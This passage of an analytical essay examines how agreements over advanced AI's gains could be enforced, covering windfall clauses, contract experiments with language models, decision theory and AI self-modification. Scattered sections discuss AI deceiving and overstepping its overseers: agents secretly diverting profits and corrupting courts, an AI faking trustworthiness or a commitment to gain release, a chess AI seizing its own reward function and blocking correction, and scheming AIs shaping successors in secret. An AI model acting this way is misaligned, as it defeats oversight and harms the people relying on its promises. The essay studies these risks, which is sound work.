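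Forethought's third proposal is merging, in which the parties would gradually combine functions that each now performs separately, until neither could easily manage alone. Members of the European Union did this with trade policy, competition law and, for many, their currency, partly to make war between them less likely. Forethought also cites a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib that major powers develop frontier AI together.

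Merging reduces what the strong party would get without an agreement. If it would lose 37.5 of its 100 units by leaving, it would no longer gain by refusing to share. Joint development of AI goes further, because neither side would get the technology first. But a member can still leave a union, as the United Kingdom did in 2020, and advanced AI might let a strong party rebuild the shared functions quickly. The location of those functions also matters, because if the joint data centres are all in one country, its government might seize them.

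Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work for an agreement this large, though it is "more hopeful than not". It suggests combining several mechanisms, but worries that leaders may find the most promising ones too strange and untested to rely on.

### The Windfall Clause

In a much more detailed proposal, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of any extreme profits they earn from advanced AI. They suggest that donations begin once a company's annual profits exceed about 1% of the world's economic output, a threshold now above a trillion dollars. The company would owe at most half of each additional dollar of profit. An earlier, shorter version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), specifies that the contract should take effect before any company has a serious prospect of such profits.

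Because a windfall is unlikely, signing has a low expected cost for a company, and it may please employees, customers and governments. The more a company expects a windfall, the less willing it should be to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues infer that signing is evidence that a company does not expect a windfall soon. The clause, like the draw, therefore depends on a veil of ignorance.

The public would benefit from the clause but promises nothing in return, so the clause is not mutual insurance. Companies might still have their own reasons to join. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models companies under pressure to deploy AI before it is safe. In the model, companies gain from joining under a wide range of conditions, and they join more often when the competition is more dangerous. They rarely want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities.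 This is encouraging if companies learn their relative strength while they are still racing. A company that already has the profits faces a different choice, because it no longer needs the others to be careful.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company that owed money under the clause would be one of the world's most powerful organisations. It might win every legal challenge, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with wide reach and a good record of enforcement, and giving the organisation that distributes the money an ownership stake in the company. They also suggest requiring the company to pay that organisation's legal fees and give it access to any AI that would help in court. They expect these measures to reduce the danger but not remove it.

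Even an uncorrupted court might not help much. According to *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, courts normally award only what the injured party lost. Suppose a company owes $100 billion and there is a 70% chance that a court would make it pay. On average, breaking the contract would cost it $70 billion plus legal fees, saving it nearly $30 billion. A company will almost always do better by breaking the contract if the worst outcome is paying what it already owed.

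The bond calculation suggests a larger penalty. But English courts strike out penalties that are "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the contract performed. They might reject a bond of 66.2 units that secured a payment of 37.5.

The analysis identifies two further problems:

- A company could break the contract before it had any windfall, for example by selling its nearly finished AI to another company that had not signed. A judge who thought a windfall was mere speculation might award nothing for the loss of it, and no court would undo the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith.
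- Courts will not order a company to carry out a promise in a deed if it received nothing in return, so the clause cannot simply be a promised gift.

Suggested repairs include a panel of experts to set the damages, though the company would try to appoint AI sceptics. A promise of unique shares may work better than a promise of money, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something that money cannot replace.

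The author shelved this work in 2023, and no leading AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's former cap on profits was the closest equivalent. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that SoftBank could have reduced its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept its old structure.

When the cap on investors' profits ended, OpenAI's nonprofit received ordinary shares, which may bring it less money than the cap would have. But the nonprofit already owns the shares, so OpenAI does not have to decide to hand over the money after becoming rich. In that respect the shares are a better commitment device than the cap was.

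Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The wording is ambiguous, so after a tenfold rise in value the fund could reach 15% if each step is a 50% rise on the last one, or 41% if each step is half of the baseline.

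Like the Windfall Clause, this plan would give away a larger share as the company grows. However, Anthropic wholly owns the fund and its board decides on additions, so the party that would have to pay also controls the device meant to bind it. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, called the announcement "more of an intention to do things in the future" than an act now, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*. Anthropic has said it will publish more about the fund's governance.

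### AI agents that would obey an order to cheat

Cullen O'Keefe has also argued that AI agents could undermine agreements that courts would otherwise enforce. States and companies act through agents, who until now have been people. If a party's AI agents will obey any order, even an illegal one, other parties have little reason to believe its promises.

In his example, two AI companies consider splitting their future profits so that neither has to race. The first worries that the second will build an agent whose goal is to make that company's shareholders richer. The agent could secretly create another agent that earned money and posted cheques directly to the shareholders. The money would never pass through the company, so a court would find it hard to reach. The agent might also corrupt the court case. The first company expects this and refuses the deal. An exchange of shares would also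 fail, since shares in the second company would be worth little if its profits went elsewhere.

O'Keefe proposes that both companies use only agents that refuse to break the law. The companies would tell these agents to treat the agreement as binding on them, and would let a neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, check the agents' training. In a dispute, neither company could use an AI system that the other could not also use. If the terms were ambiguous, the agents would follow the stricter reading.

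Such agents would act like Ulysses' crew, ignoring an order to untie the captain. O'Keefe says the arrangement would probably not be completely secure. The inspector must be able to predict how an agent will behave when far more is at stake than during the inspection, and the company must not be able to train a more obedient replacement in secret. Between great powers, the agents would also need a law to follow that the strong party could not rewrite. If an agent could change its own goals, inspecting it once would not be enough.

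### Contracts that language models negotiate

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested whether enforceable contracts help language models cooperate. In their benchmark, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of 16 coloured squares from one corner to the opposite corner. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. Players score 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip left over, and nothing if they don't reach it.

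The players can promise to pay for some of each other's moves. Without a contract, they can break these promises, and on average the models left 32% of them unfulfilled, sometimes because they had run out of chips. Wyse and colleagues compared this with three types of contract, which the players negotiated before moving:

- **Coded trading contract:** the players agree on which squares each will pay for. Another model turns the agreement into code, which transfers the chips automatically. A player who cannot supply a promised chip scores zero.
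- **Natural-language trading contract:** the players make the same kind of agreement but leave it as a conversation. A judge model rereads it every turn to decide whether it covers the move.
- **Points contract:** each player can promise to give the other up to 20 of its own points if it reaches the goal, and the game transfers them at the end.

Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. They were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models, all of which now have successors. With coded trading contracts, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

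On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with a natural-language one. The natural-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but they were usually not quite enough to reach the goal. The players still needed to trade, but those with natural-language contracts made about half as many further deals. When they refused a deal, they usually explained that their contract made it unnecessary. A written agreement can therefore do harm if the parties wrongly believe it covers everything.

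Half of the boards were unequal. One player could reach the goal alone, and the other needed at least one of that player's chips. Coded trading contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. About half of these contracts assigned each player the same number of squares, even though the stronger player could have demanded more. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to spot better deals and settled for balanced ones. More capable models might demand better terms.

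The experiment shows what contracts can do when enforcement is perfect, since neither player could disable the code or bribe the judge. It does not test insurance, because the players could see who was stronger before they negotiated. This matters because a stronger player could negotiate a one-sided contract, which the game enforced as reliably as a fairer one. In the points contracts, only one player was promised any points on 39% of the unequal boards, and a stronger player that made a take-it-or-leave-it offer came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

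## Keeping the agreement because of how one decides

Bonds, courts and hostages keep a strong party to an agreement by penalizing a breach or making it impossible. Some philosophers and decision theorists think a rational party may not need them. They argue, against Hobbes's Foole, that if it was rational to make an agreement, it can also be rational to keep it, even at a loss and with nobody left to punish a breach. If they are right, then even after every outside restraint has failed, a weak party could rely on a strong one that reasons well.

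### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier returned to the problem of Hume's knave by asking which disposition a self-interested person would choose to have. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever gives it the most utility. A constrained maximiser does its part in a fair joint arrangement if it expects the others to do theirs and expects to be better off than if nobody cooperated. Otherwise, it acts like a straightforward maximiser.

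The constrained maximiser gives up chances to cheat, but people who recognise it will make agreements with it that they would refuse a straightforward maximiser. If nobody could tell the two apart, the straightforward maximiser would do better by pretending to be constrained. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but sometimes get them wrong.

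The draw of 100 and 25 units shows how good that judgement has to be. Suppose that everyone meets a random partner before the draw, and that a fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other and agree to share with probability p. With probability q, a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind, and then only the constrained one would share. In all other cases there is no agreement and each party expects 7.5. The expected utilities are

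constrained: 7.5 + 0.406rp − 1.047(1 − r)q

straightforward: 7.5 + 1.453rq

so the constrained maximiser does better if

p/q > 3.58 + 2.58(1 − r)/r

The table assumes that constrained maximisers recognise each other 90% of the time. It shows the highest rate at which they can misjudge straightforward maximisers and still benefit from their disposition, both for the draw and for the contest for 10,000 units at even odds.

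| Constrained maximisers in the population | Draw of 100 and 25 | Contest for 10,000 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 48% |
| 50% | 15% | 76% |
| 90% | 23% | 82% |

A constrained maximiser can do well in the contest even if it is often fooled, but in the draw it must judge character well, especially where constrained maximisers are rare. Gauthier's example used payoffs of 1 for cheating, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for no cooperation and 0 for being cheated. With these payoffs and a population split evenly between the two types, p has to be more than three times q.

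Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier never explains how people come to internalise this disposition. This omission matters for agreements made behind a veil because a party's partner assesses its disposition before the draw, but the party has to pay after it. A party might really have the disposition when it is assessed and lose it after receiving 100 units.

### Resolute choice

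The philosopher Edward McClennen reached a similar view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), where he compared three ways of dealing with a plan that one will later want to abandon. A myopic chooser adopts the plan and then drops it. A sophisticated chooser foresees dropping it and considers only plans it will still want to carry out later. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out.

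Two sophisticated parties to the draw would expect a breach, so they would either make no agreement and expect 7.5 each, or pay for a commitment device. If the device cost each of them 3 units, equal sharing would leave each with 59.5 units, worth 7.714. Two resolute parties wouldn't need the device and would get 7.906 each. McClennen argues for resoluteness on the ground that resolute people do better by their own standards, and Gauthier came to argue along the same lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both hold that being rational means following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns, which is not always the way that picks the best act each time.

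The philosopher Michael Bratman also thinks that rational people should stick to their plans, partly because they may later regret abandoning them. A saver who keeps postponing her retirement contributions will regret it, but a strong party that breaks its agreement may not, so Bratman's account gives that party much less reason to share.

### The hitchhiker and the toxin

Two thought experiments test whether it is rational to carry out what it was rational to intend.

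The first comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at night. Another driver stops, and the man promises her a reward if she takes him home, where his money is. He never does anything that he expects to be worse for him, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him. He also can't lie convincingly, so the driver sees that he won't pay and leaves him there.

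A man who would pay gets the lift, and this disposition can be better for him even if the driver sometimes misjudges people. Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000 to him, the reward is $100, and she judges correctly with probability a. He expects $900 × a if he would pay and $1,000 × (1 − a) if he would not, so he does better as someone who would pay once a exceeds about 53%.

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), the other person does not need to be paid. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness and no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and nobody has to drink to keep it. Kavka rules out using side bets or hypnosis to form the intention. Most people would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars, but by the afternoon they have nothing to gain by drinking. Someone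 who knows this will find it hard to form the intention.

Kavka assumes that the billionaire can read intentions perfectly. Wapner (2024) considers an imperfect test and puts current lie detection at roughly 70% to 80% accuracy. At 75%, a person who says she intends to drink has a 75% chance of getting the money if she is telling the truth and a 25% chance if she is lying. Sincerely intending to drink would therefore still be worth $500,000 more on average than lying about it.

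Gauthier and McClennen conclude that a person who did well to adopt the plan is rationally required to drink the toxin. Many philosophers find this absurd, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports no general agreement on the question. Fewer people object to paying the driver, perhaps because she has done the man a favour and he owes her the money whatever decision theory recommends. The toxin puzzle is a better test of Gauthier and McClennen's view because nobody in it is owed anything.

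The draw differs from both cases because a strong party that keeps the agreement ends up worse off than if it had never agreed. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier proposed that a plan is rational to carry out only if, when the time comes, doing so still leaves the agent better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The hitchhiker passes this test because he is home and $100 poorer instead of stuck in the desert, and the drinker passes because she is ill but has a million dollars. A strong party that shares gets 7.906, but it would have had 10 without any agreement, so Gauthier's test, applied literally, permits it to break the agreement. Insurance always leaves whoever turns out not to need it worse off than if they had gone without, so a strong party needs a more demanding principle than Gauthier's to share because of how it decides.

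### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2009, describes a puzzle that has the same structure as the draw. A being called Omega, which is perfectly honest and can predict anyone's decisions, says it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for $100, after which it will never return. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over $100 on tails.

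| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but after tails, paying just loses $100. Someone who knew about the game in advance could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if they refused to pay. Nesov rules this out by having Omega explain the game only after the toss, so only a person's way of reasoning could make them pay.

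The two most common decision theories recommend refusing. Causal decision theory chooses the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theory chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Once the coin has landed tails, neither the effects of agreeing nor the news it gives includes $10,000. But *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference page, points out that a follower of either theory would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. The strong party in the draw changes its mind in the same way after learning it is strong.

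Wei Dai proposed an alternative that August, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives everything the AI remembers and observes as input and must return an output. The algorithm considers every place where its output makes a difference, including inside any predictor working out what it would do. It then returns the output with the best average result across all the possible worlds it cared about at the start. It weights those worlds by their original probabilities, so it never sets the probability of the other side of the coin to zero.

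In Dai's version of the mugging, the AI starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends with nothing if the coin lands one way and $10,100 if it lands the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way. The difference is again $4,950, so the AI pays.

People came to call this approach updateless decision theory. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a later form of it, which chooses a whole policy f, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input:

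EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum is over every possible history E. M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows policy f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the policy with the highest sum before looking at its input, then does what that policy prescribes for the input it receives.

Despite its name, an updateless agent still uses what it observes. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. An agent that wants to make accurate predictions will adopt a policy of giving red a probability of 4/9 after one red ball has been removed, as ordinary probability theory recommends. An updateless agent's choices differ from an ordinary agent's only when someone's treatment of the agent in one case depends on what it would do in another.

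### The strong party as the one Omega asks

The steps in the draw are the same:

1. Before the draw, the party compares two policies, "share if strong" and "keep everything if strong".
2. It works out how the other party would treat it under each policy if it turned out weak.
3. It finds the policy with the higher expected utility at even odds.
4. It draws 100 units. It does not recalculate with its new knowledge, but does what that policy prescribes.

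The second step decides the result. Let a be the chance that the other party would have shared if it had been strong, given that this party's policy is to share, and let b be the same chance if this party's policy is to keep everything. Sharing costs this party 2.094 when it is strong, and receiving help is worth 2.906 when it is weak. Since either is equally likely, sharing is the better policy only if

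2.906 × (a − b) > 2.094

so a has to exceed b by more than 72 percentage points. The necessary difference is always the cost of paying divided by the benefit of receiving.

| | Given up after the reveal | Received in the opposite case | Necessary difference, a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | $100 | $10,000 | 1 point |
| Contest for 10,000 units | 0.301 | 3.699 | 8 points |
| Draw of 100 and 25 units | 2.094 | 2.906 | 72 points |

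The requirement here is stricter than the earlier one, that an honest party have at least 72% confidence in its partner before signing. The other party must have been willing to share because this one would, and unwilling otherwise. If it would have shared no matter what, a and b are equal and a self-interested updateless party keeps its 100 units, so someone who keeps every promise unconditionally gives such a party no reason to reciprocate.

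The dependence can arise in two ways. One party may have judged the other's character before agreeing, as Gauthier's translucent people do and as software agents might by reading each other's code. Or the two may reason so similarly that whatever one concludes about sharing, the other would have concluded too.

Similarity between agents is not enough to make them keep the agreement once they learn who is strong. Two exact copies of an agent in a prisoner's dilemma will both cooperate if each assumes that the other will make the same choice, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows that being updateless makes no difference in such games. But if the copies take part in the draw, they learn different things. The copy with 100 units knows that its twin has only 25 and has nothing to give back. It will share only if it is also updateless, meaning that it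 reasons as though it did not yet know which copy it was.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game that needs no supernatural predictor. Alice receives a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then states the probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob's payoffs make it best for him to state what he believes. If Alice has a low card, she is tempted to show it, because she will then lose nothing. But if that is her policy, Bob only has to understand what sort of player she is to know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has a high card. This policy costs her 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card.

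### "But I know that I won"

The obvious objection is that the strong party now knows it is strong. Nesov conceded that paying the $100 seems absurd once the coin has landed and there is no chance of receiving the $10,000.

Defenders reply that an agent who wants to be the kind that pays has to pay when asked. If the coin had come up heads and Omega had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but you would have refused me", that agent would wish it had a different disposition. *Another attempt to explain UDT* makes the same case by counting consequences. By assumption, one decision determines what happens under both heads and tails, and the two have equal weight, so the agent should count both.

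One forum commenter designed a symmetric version to make this more persuasive. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. Agents who ignore the other side see no reason to pay and always end with nothing, while agents who take it into account end with $9,900. So even an agent who cares only about what does happen can end up with less money by ignoring outcomes that didn't happen. But this doesn't settle the original case, where the agent who pays on tails ends up with less than the one who refuses.

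The disagreement is partly about what counts as the agent's interest. A party that cares only about its payoff in the actual outcome loses by sharing, whatever it would have received in the other outcome. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating keeping the agreement as cooperation with one's past self, separate from ordinary decision theory. This makes the advice to share easier to accept but also optional, since a strong party may not care what its past self wanted.

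The argument is easier to defend as advice about what kind of agent to be, build or deal with. Before the draw, a person choosing an agent to represent them in it has good reason to pick one that will share, if the other side can tell that it will.

### Choosing which earlier self to honour

The policy an updateless party chooses depends on the state of knowledge it starts from. Suppose the parties agree to equal shares at even odds, and later news raises one party's chance of drawing 100 units to 70%. Judged from before the news, "share if strong" is the better policy. Judged from after the news, the party's expected utility is 8.5 without an agreement and 7.906 with it, so it would choose to keep everything. A strong party looking for an excuse could therefore claim to honour its past self, but choose the past self that had already heard the news.

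Going back further can increase what a party owes. If the party goes back to a point where it didn't know who it would be at all, it is in something like Harsanyi's position, weighing everyone's interests equally. Most people who sign a treaty or contract do not think they are taking on such a large obligation.

For an actual agreement, the natural starting point is the moment of signing, with the knowledge the parties shared then. An earlier starting point includes obligations they never discussed, and a later one lets a party that has received good news escape the agreement. Writing down the odds and assumptions at signing would make the starting point harder to dispute later.

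However, *Embedded Agency* notes that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. This is easy to assume in a draw with two outcomes, but much less plausible in an agreement about advanced AI, where a strong party could later have options that neither side had imagined when they signed.

A commenter on Nesov's post raised the related problem that another predictor might reward people who *refuse* to pay Omega. If an agent will meet either Omega or a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting the other being is below about 33%. The reply is that an agent should use the probabilities it actually has, and a person facing a known Omega has no reason to think the opposite being equally likely. In most agreements, keeping one's word is also clearly the better policy, because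 partners tend to prefer people who do. But a government whose supporters reward it for being ruthless might be closer to the commenter's case.

### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Gauthier reasons that an act is rational because it comes from a rational disposition. Parfit used an example based on Thomas Schelling's work to show why this inference needs care. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all even if he obeys, so he takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational. He starts begging the robber to kill the children he loves. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave.

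Taking the drug was rational, and Moe does better because he raves, but the raving is still irrational. Similarly, a strong party could admit that it was sensible to become a promise-keeper and still think that keeping this promise would be foolish.

Gauthier could answer that Moe's drug stops him from deliberating, whereas a constrained maximiser deliberates well and reaches a conclusion they can defend. Whether this answer succeeds depends on whether reasoning well means picking the best act or reasoning in a way that tends to leave the reasoner better off.

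Decision theorists argue over the same question in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. One box contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the chooser to take only that box after seeing the money. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that this has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose functional decision theory is a successor to Dai's theory, recommend taking only the second box because those who do so get rich. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that taking both is rational because it brings $1,000 more than taking only the second, whatever that box contains. People who take both mostly leave with only $1,000, but in his view that is because the predictor rewards irrationality.

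Payoffs alone cannot settle this, because for any decision theory one could invent a powerful being that destroys anyone who uses it. *Achilles Heels* describes such a being for one theory. Defenders can reply that this being punishes people for how they think, while the driver in the desert cares only about whether the man will pay, so a man who would pay out of pride also gets the lift.

Another critic, in *Functional Decision Theory*, asks what it means to suppose that a decision procedure had produced a different result. The result of a fixed calculation is a mathematical fact, so applying the theory requires working out what would follow if mathematics were different, and it is unclear whether that question has an answer. The objection is most serious when the only connection between two parties is that they reason alike. If one party instead judged the other by its past behaviour, a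 and b can be estimated from how often such judgements are right.

Even if updateless choice is rational, the strong party may not use it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a decision theory can maximise expected utility in its own sense without its users gaining more resources than others. The election, market or war that produces a strong party may favour those who break promises at the right moment. For an assessor, an argument about how the party ought to decide is therefore a poor substitute for evidence about how it does decide.

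### Agents that nobody predicted

Some strong parties have no updateless reason to share. Gauthier's Purple People were already much stronger when they first met the Greens, so the Greens could not have made their treatment of the Purples depend on what the Purples would do. An updateless Purple who imagines the positions reversed sees no gain from a policy of mercy, because a and b are equal.

It matters less whether the agent was ever actually uncertain. The person Omega asks hears about the game only after the coin has landed, and updateless theory still recommends paying, because it evaluates policies using a set of initial probabilities, which need not match any doubt the agent remembers. However, an agent that gives the opposite outcome no weight in those probabilities sees no expected benefit to weigh against what it would give up by sharing. An AI built after the reveal to serve the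 winner might be like this.

Soares applied this reasoning to humanity in 2022. Some people had suggested that a superintelligent AI would leave humans a small part of the universe even if it didn't care about them, because agents that use updateless or similar decision theories cooperate. Soares replied that such agents cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want, and that they will exploit a partner that cooperates no matter what they do.

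He considers people who have an AI under their control and offer to release it in return for half the universe. They would release a sharer, an AI that would keep the agreement, with probability a, and a traitor, one that would keep everything, with probability b. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount does better as a sharer only if a/2 > b, so people would have to be more than twice as likely to release a sharer as a traitor. If they merely guess that there is a 50% chance the AI will share, and release it because they find an average of a quarter of the universe acceptable, they release both kinds equally often. The AI then does better as a traitor and has a strong incentive to appear trustworthy when it isn't.

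Soares doesn't rule out such a bargain, but he says people would need to understand the AI's mind well enough to know what it would do in the distant future, and to check that what it planned to give them was what they wanted. He argues that people with that much understanding could probably build an AI that treated them well without any bargain. He also expects a superintelligence to escape their control before the question arose.

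His argument shows that a party's decision theory does not by itself protect the weak. Before the reveal, they also need to be able to recognise a cheat and to have something they can withhold from it. The argument does not show that an AI would break an agreement with people who could tell a sharer from a traitor, or that an AI which cares about people would treat them badly.

### When there was no agreement

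A person who pays Omega never promised to. If paying is still rational, then a strong party might owe something to people it never made an agreement with, only because it would have agreed behind a veil of ignorance. Rawls appeared to use this kind of argument, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected it in *The Original Position* (1973), writing that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all."

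In one of Dworkin's examples, two poker players find in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing in the hand. The other refuses because he knows he is going to win, though he would certainly have accepted the rule if someone had proposed it before the game. Dworkin says the reason to throw in the hand is that doing so is fair, and that mentioning what the player would have accepted only points out this fairness without adding another reason.

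His other examples are closer to the draw:

- The owner of a painting doesn't know its value on Monday and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody may force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday.
- Someone holding a ticket on a long shot would gladly sell it before the race for twice what he paid. It doesn't follow that another person may take it for that price when the horse is about to win.

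Dworkin distinguishes a person's antecedent interest, which depends on what he knows when he chooses, from his actual interest, which depends on how things turn out. Equal sharing is in both parties' antecedent interest but in the actual interest of only the weak one. Sharing would have been a good bet before the parties knew who was strong, but that does not make it fair to enforce it against someone who never agreed to it.

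Updateless choice leads to largely the same conclusions as Dworkin's in these cases. Nobody's conduct on Monday depended on whether the owner would give up his painting on Wednesday, so a policy of giving it up would have gained him nothing. Omega, unlike Dworkin's buyer, had already made its payment conditional on what the person would do. Where an updateless reason exists, it comes from that dependence, not from hypothetical consent. It gives the strong party a reason to act, but it doesn't give the weak party an enforceable right.

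The poker player could have such a reason. If his opponent would have folded a winning hand of her own, but only for someone who would do the same for her, then his policy affected how she would have treated him. In practice he has little evidence that she would have folded, and because he is about to win, he will tend to doubt it. Without an agreement, the weak party has to persuade him of what she would have done in a hand that nobody played.

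An actual agreement supports the weak party in two more ways. Dworkin thinks a real contract is in itself an argument for holding people to its terms, even someone who misjudged his interests when he signed. Signing is also some evidence of dependence, because people usually sign only if they expect the other side to keep its word. The evidence is stronger if the parties investigated each other first and would have walked away from someone they distrusted. If both would have signed with anybody, the signature still creates an obligation, but gives a purely self-interested updateless party no reason to honour it.

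## When an AI can rewrite its own commitments

An AI that can change its own code can bind itself in a way that people can't. Before the reveal, it could rewrite its values so that it will want to share if it turns out strong, and let the other party inspect the result. But the same ability might let it delete the commitment after drawing the 100 units. What it does then depends largely on whether it values keeping the agreement as an end in itself or only as a means to something else.

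### Which goals survive rewriting

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any intelligent system will protect its goals from change. A system whose goal is to win at chess would expect to win fewer games if that goal changed, so it has a reason to keep it.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into a mathematical model and looked for cases where it fails. At every step, their agent chooses an action and the program or utility function it will use at the next step. They found that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees how changing itself would affect its later behavior and judges that future by its current utility function.

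An agent may damage its goals without noticing if it ignores the effects of a change, or may change them deliberately if it judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an AI plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns the highest score. After that, it only needs to stop anyone from changing the function back.

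Suppose an AI in the draw meets both conditions. Before the draw, it adds a bonus of v to its utility for keeping the agreement. If it then draws 100 units, its utility is 7.906 + v if it shares and 10 if it keeps everything, so it will share if v is above 2.094, the size of the temptation. It will also leave the bonus in place, because deleting the bonus would lead it to break the agreement, which is worth only 10 by its current values.

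The result changes if, instead of this bonus, the AI has only a rule in its program to share if strong. The rule was useful before the draw because the other party would not have signed without it. After the draw, deleting it raises the AI's utility from 7.906 to 10. The rule survives only if it also controls the AI's decisions about rewriting itself. This is possible in Everitt and colleagues' model, where a program can keep choosing itself as the next program even when another would serve the agent's goals better. Someone inspecting an AI therefore has to check both whether its code contains the promise and what decides whether that code changes.

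A fixed bonus can also fail. A bonus of 3 is enough in the draw, but not if the stakes are 100 times as large and the temptation ten times as large.

An AI that protects its goals can still have reason to add the bonus. Everitt and colleagues assume that nothing the agent observes depends on how it has modified itself, which is false if another party reads its code and responds. If that party will share only with an AI that has the bonus, adding it raises the AI's expected utility from 7.5 to 7.906, measured by the values it had before the change. Omohundro allowed for exceptions like this, such as an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its goals and shows it to an opponent to deter an attack.

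An AI that could fake the bonus would do better still, with an expected utility of 8.953, so the inspection has to detect fakes.

### Retraining and successors

An AI that would never delete its own commitment can still lose it if its developers retrain the AI. A promise built into an AI's values therefore binds a company only if the company can neither change those values nor use a different AI.

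The AI may also be replaced by a successor that never promised anything. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, Redwood Research, June 2025) considers what a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its developers' goals, can expect from the models that replace it. A successor might have similar goals, or might reward the earlier AI for its help. The earlier AI might also try to shape its successor's training in secret. The essay considers all three unreliable, because developers can vary the training so that goals differ between generations, the two AIs cannot agree on terms in advance, and the earlier AI would be attempting in secret what its own developers had failed to do openly. An AI that wanted its successor to keep promises the earlier AI had made would face much the same obstacles.

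By default, even a single model forgets each conversation, so it may not carry a promise into the next. Redwood Research suggests putting a summary of the agreement in later prompts or, probably better in practice, training the model on documents about the agreement. The essay also warns that a model may behave like different characters in different contexts, so the one that agreed may not be the one that has to comply.

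### Programs that read each other

If two agents can read each other's code, they may be able to cooperate without later punishment. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium for games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

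The simplest cooperative program for a prisoner's dilemma checks whether the other program's code is identical to its own, cooperates if so, and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate even if they play only once, and neither player would gain by submitting a different program, because the remaining copy would defect against it. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one copy's code would make the other defect, even though the comment has no effect on what the code does. A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its move, but two such programs would simulate each other without end.

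*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that avoids both problems. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

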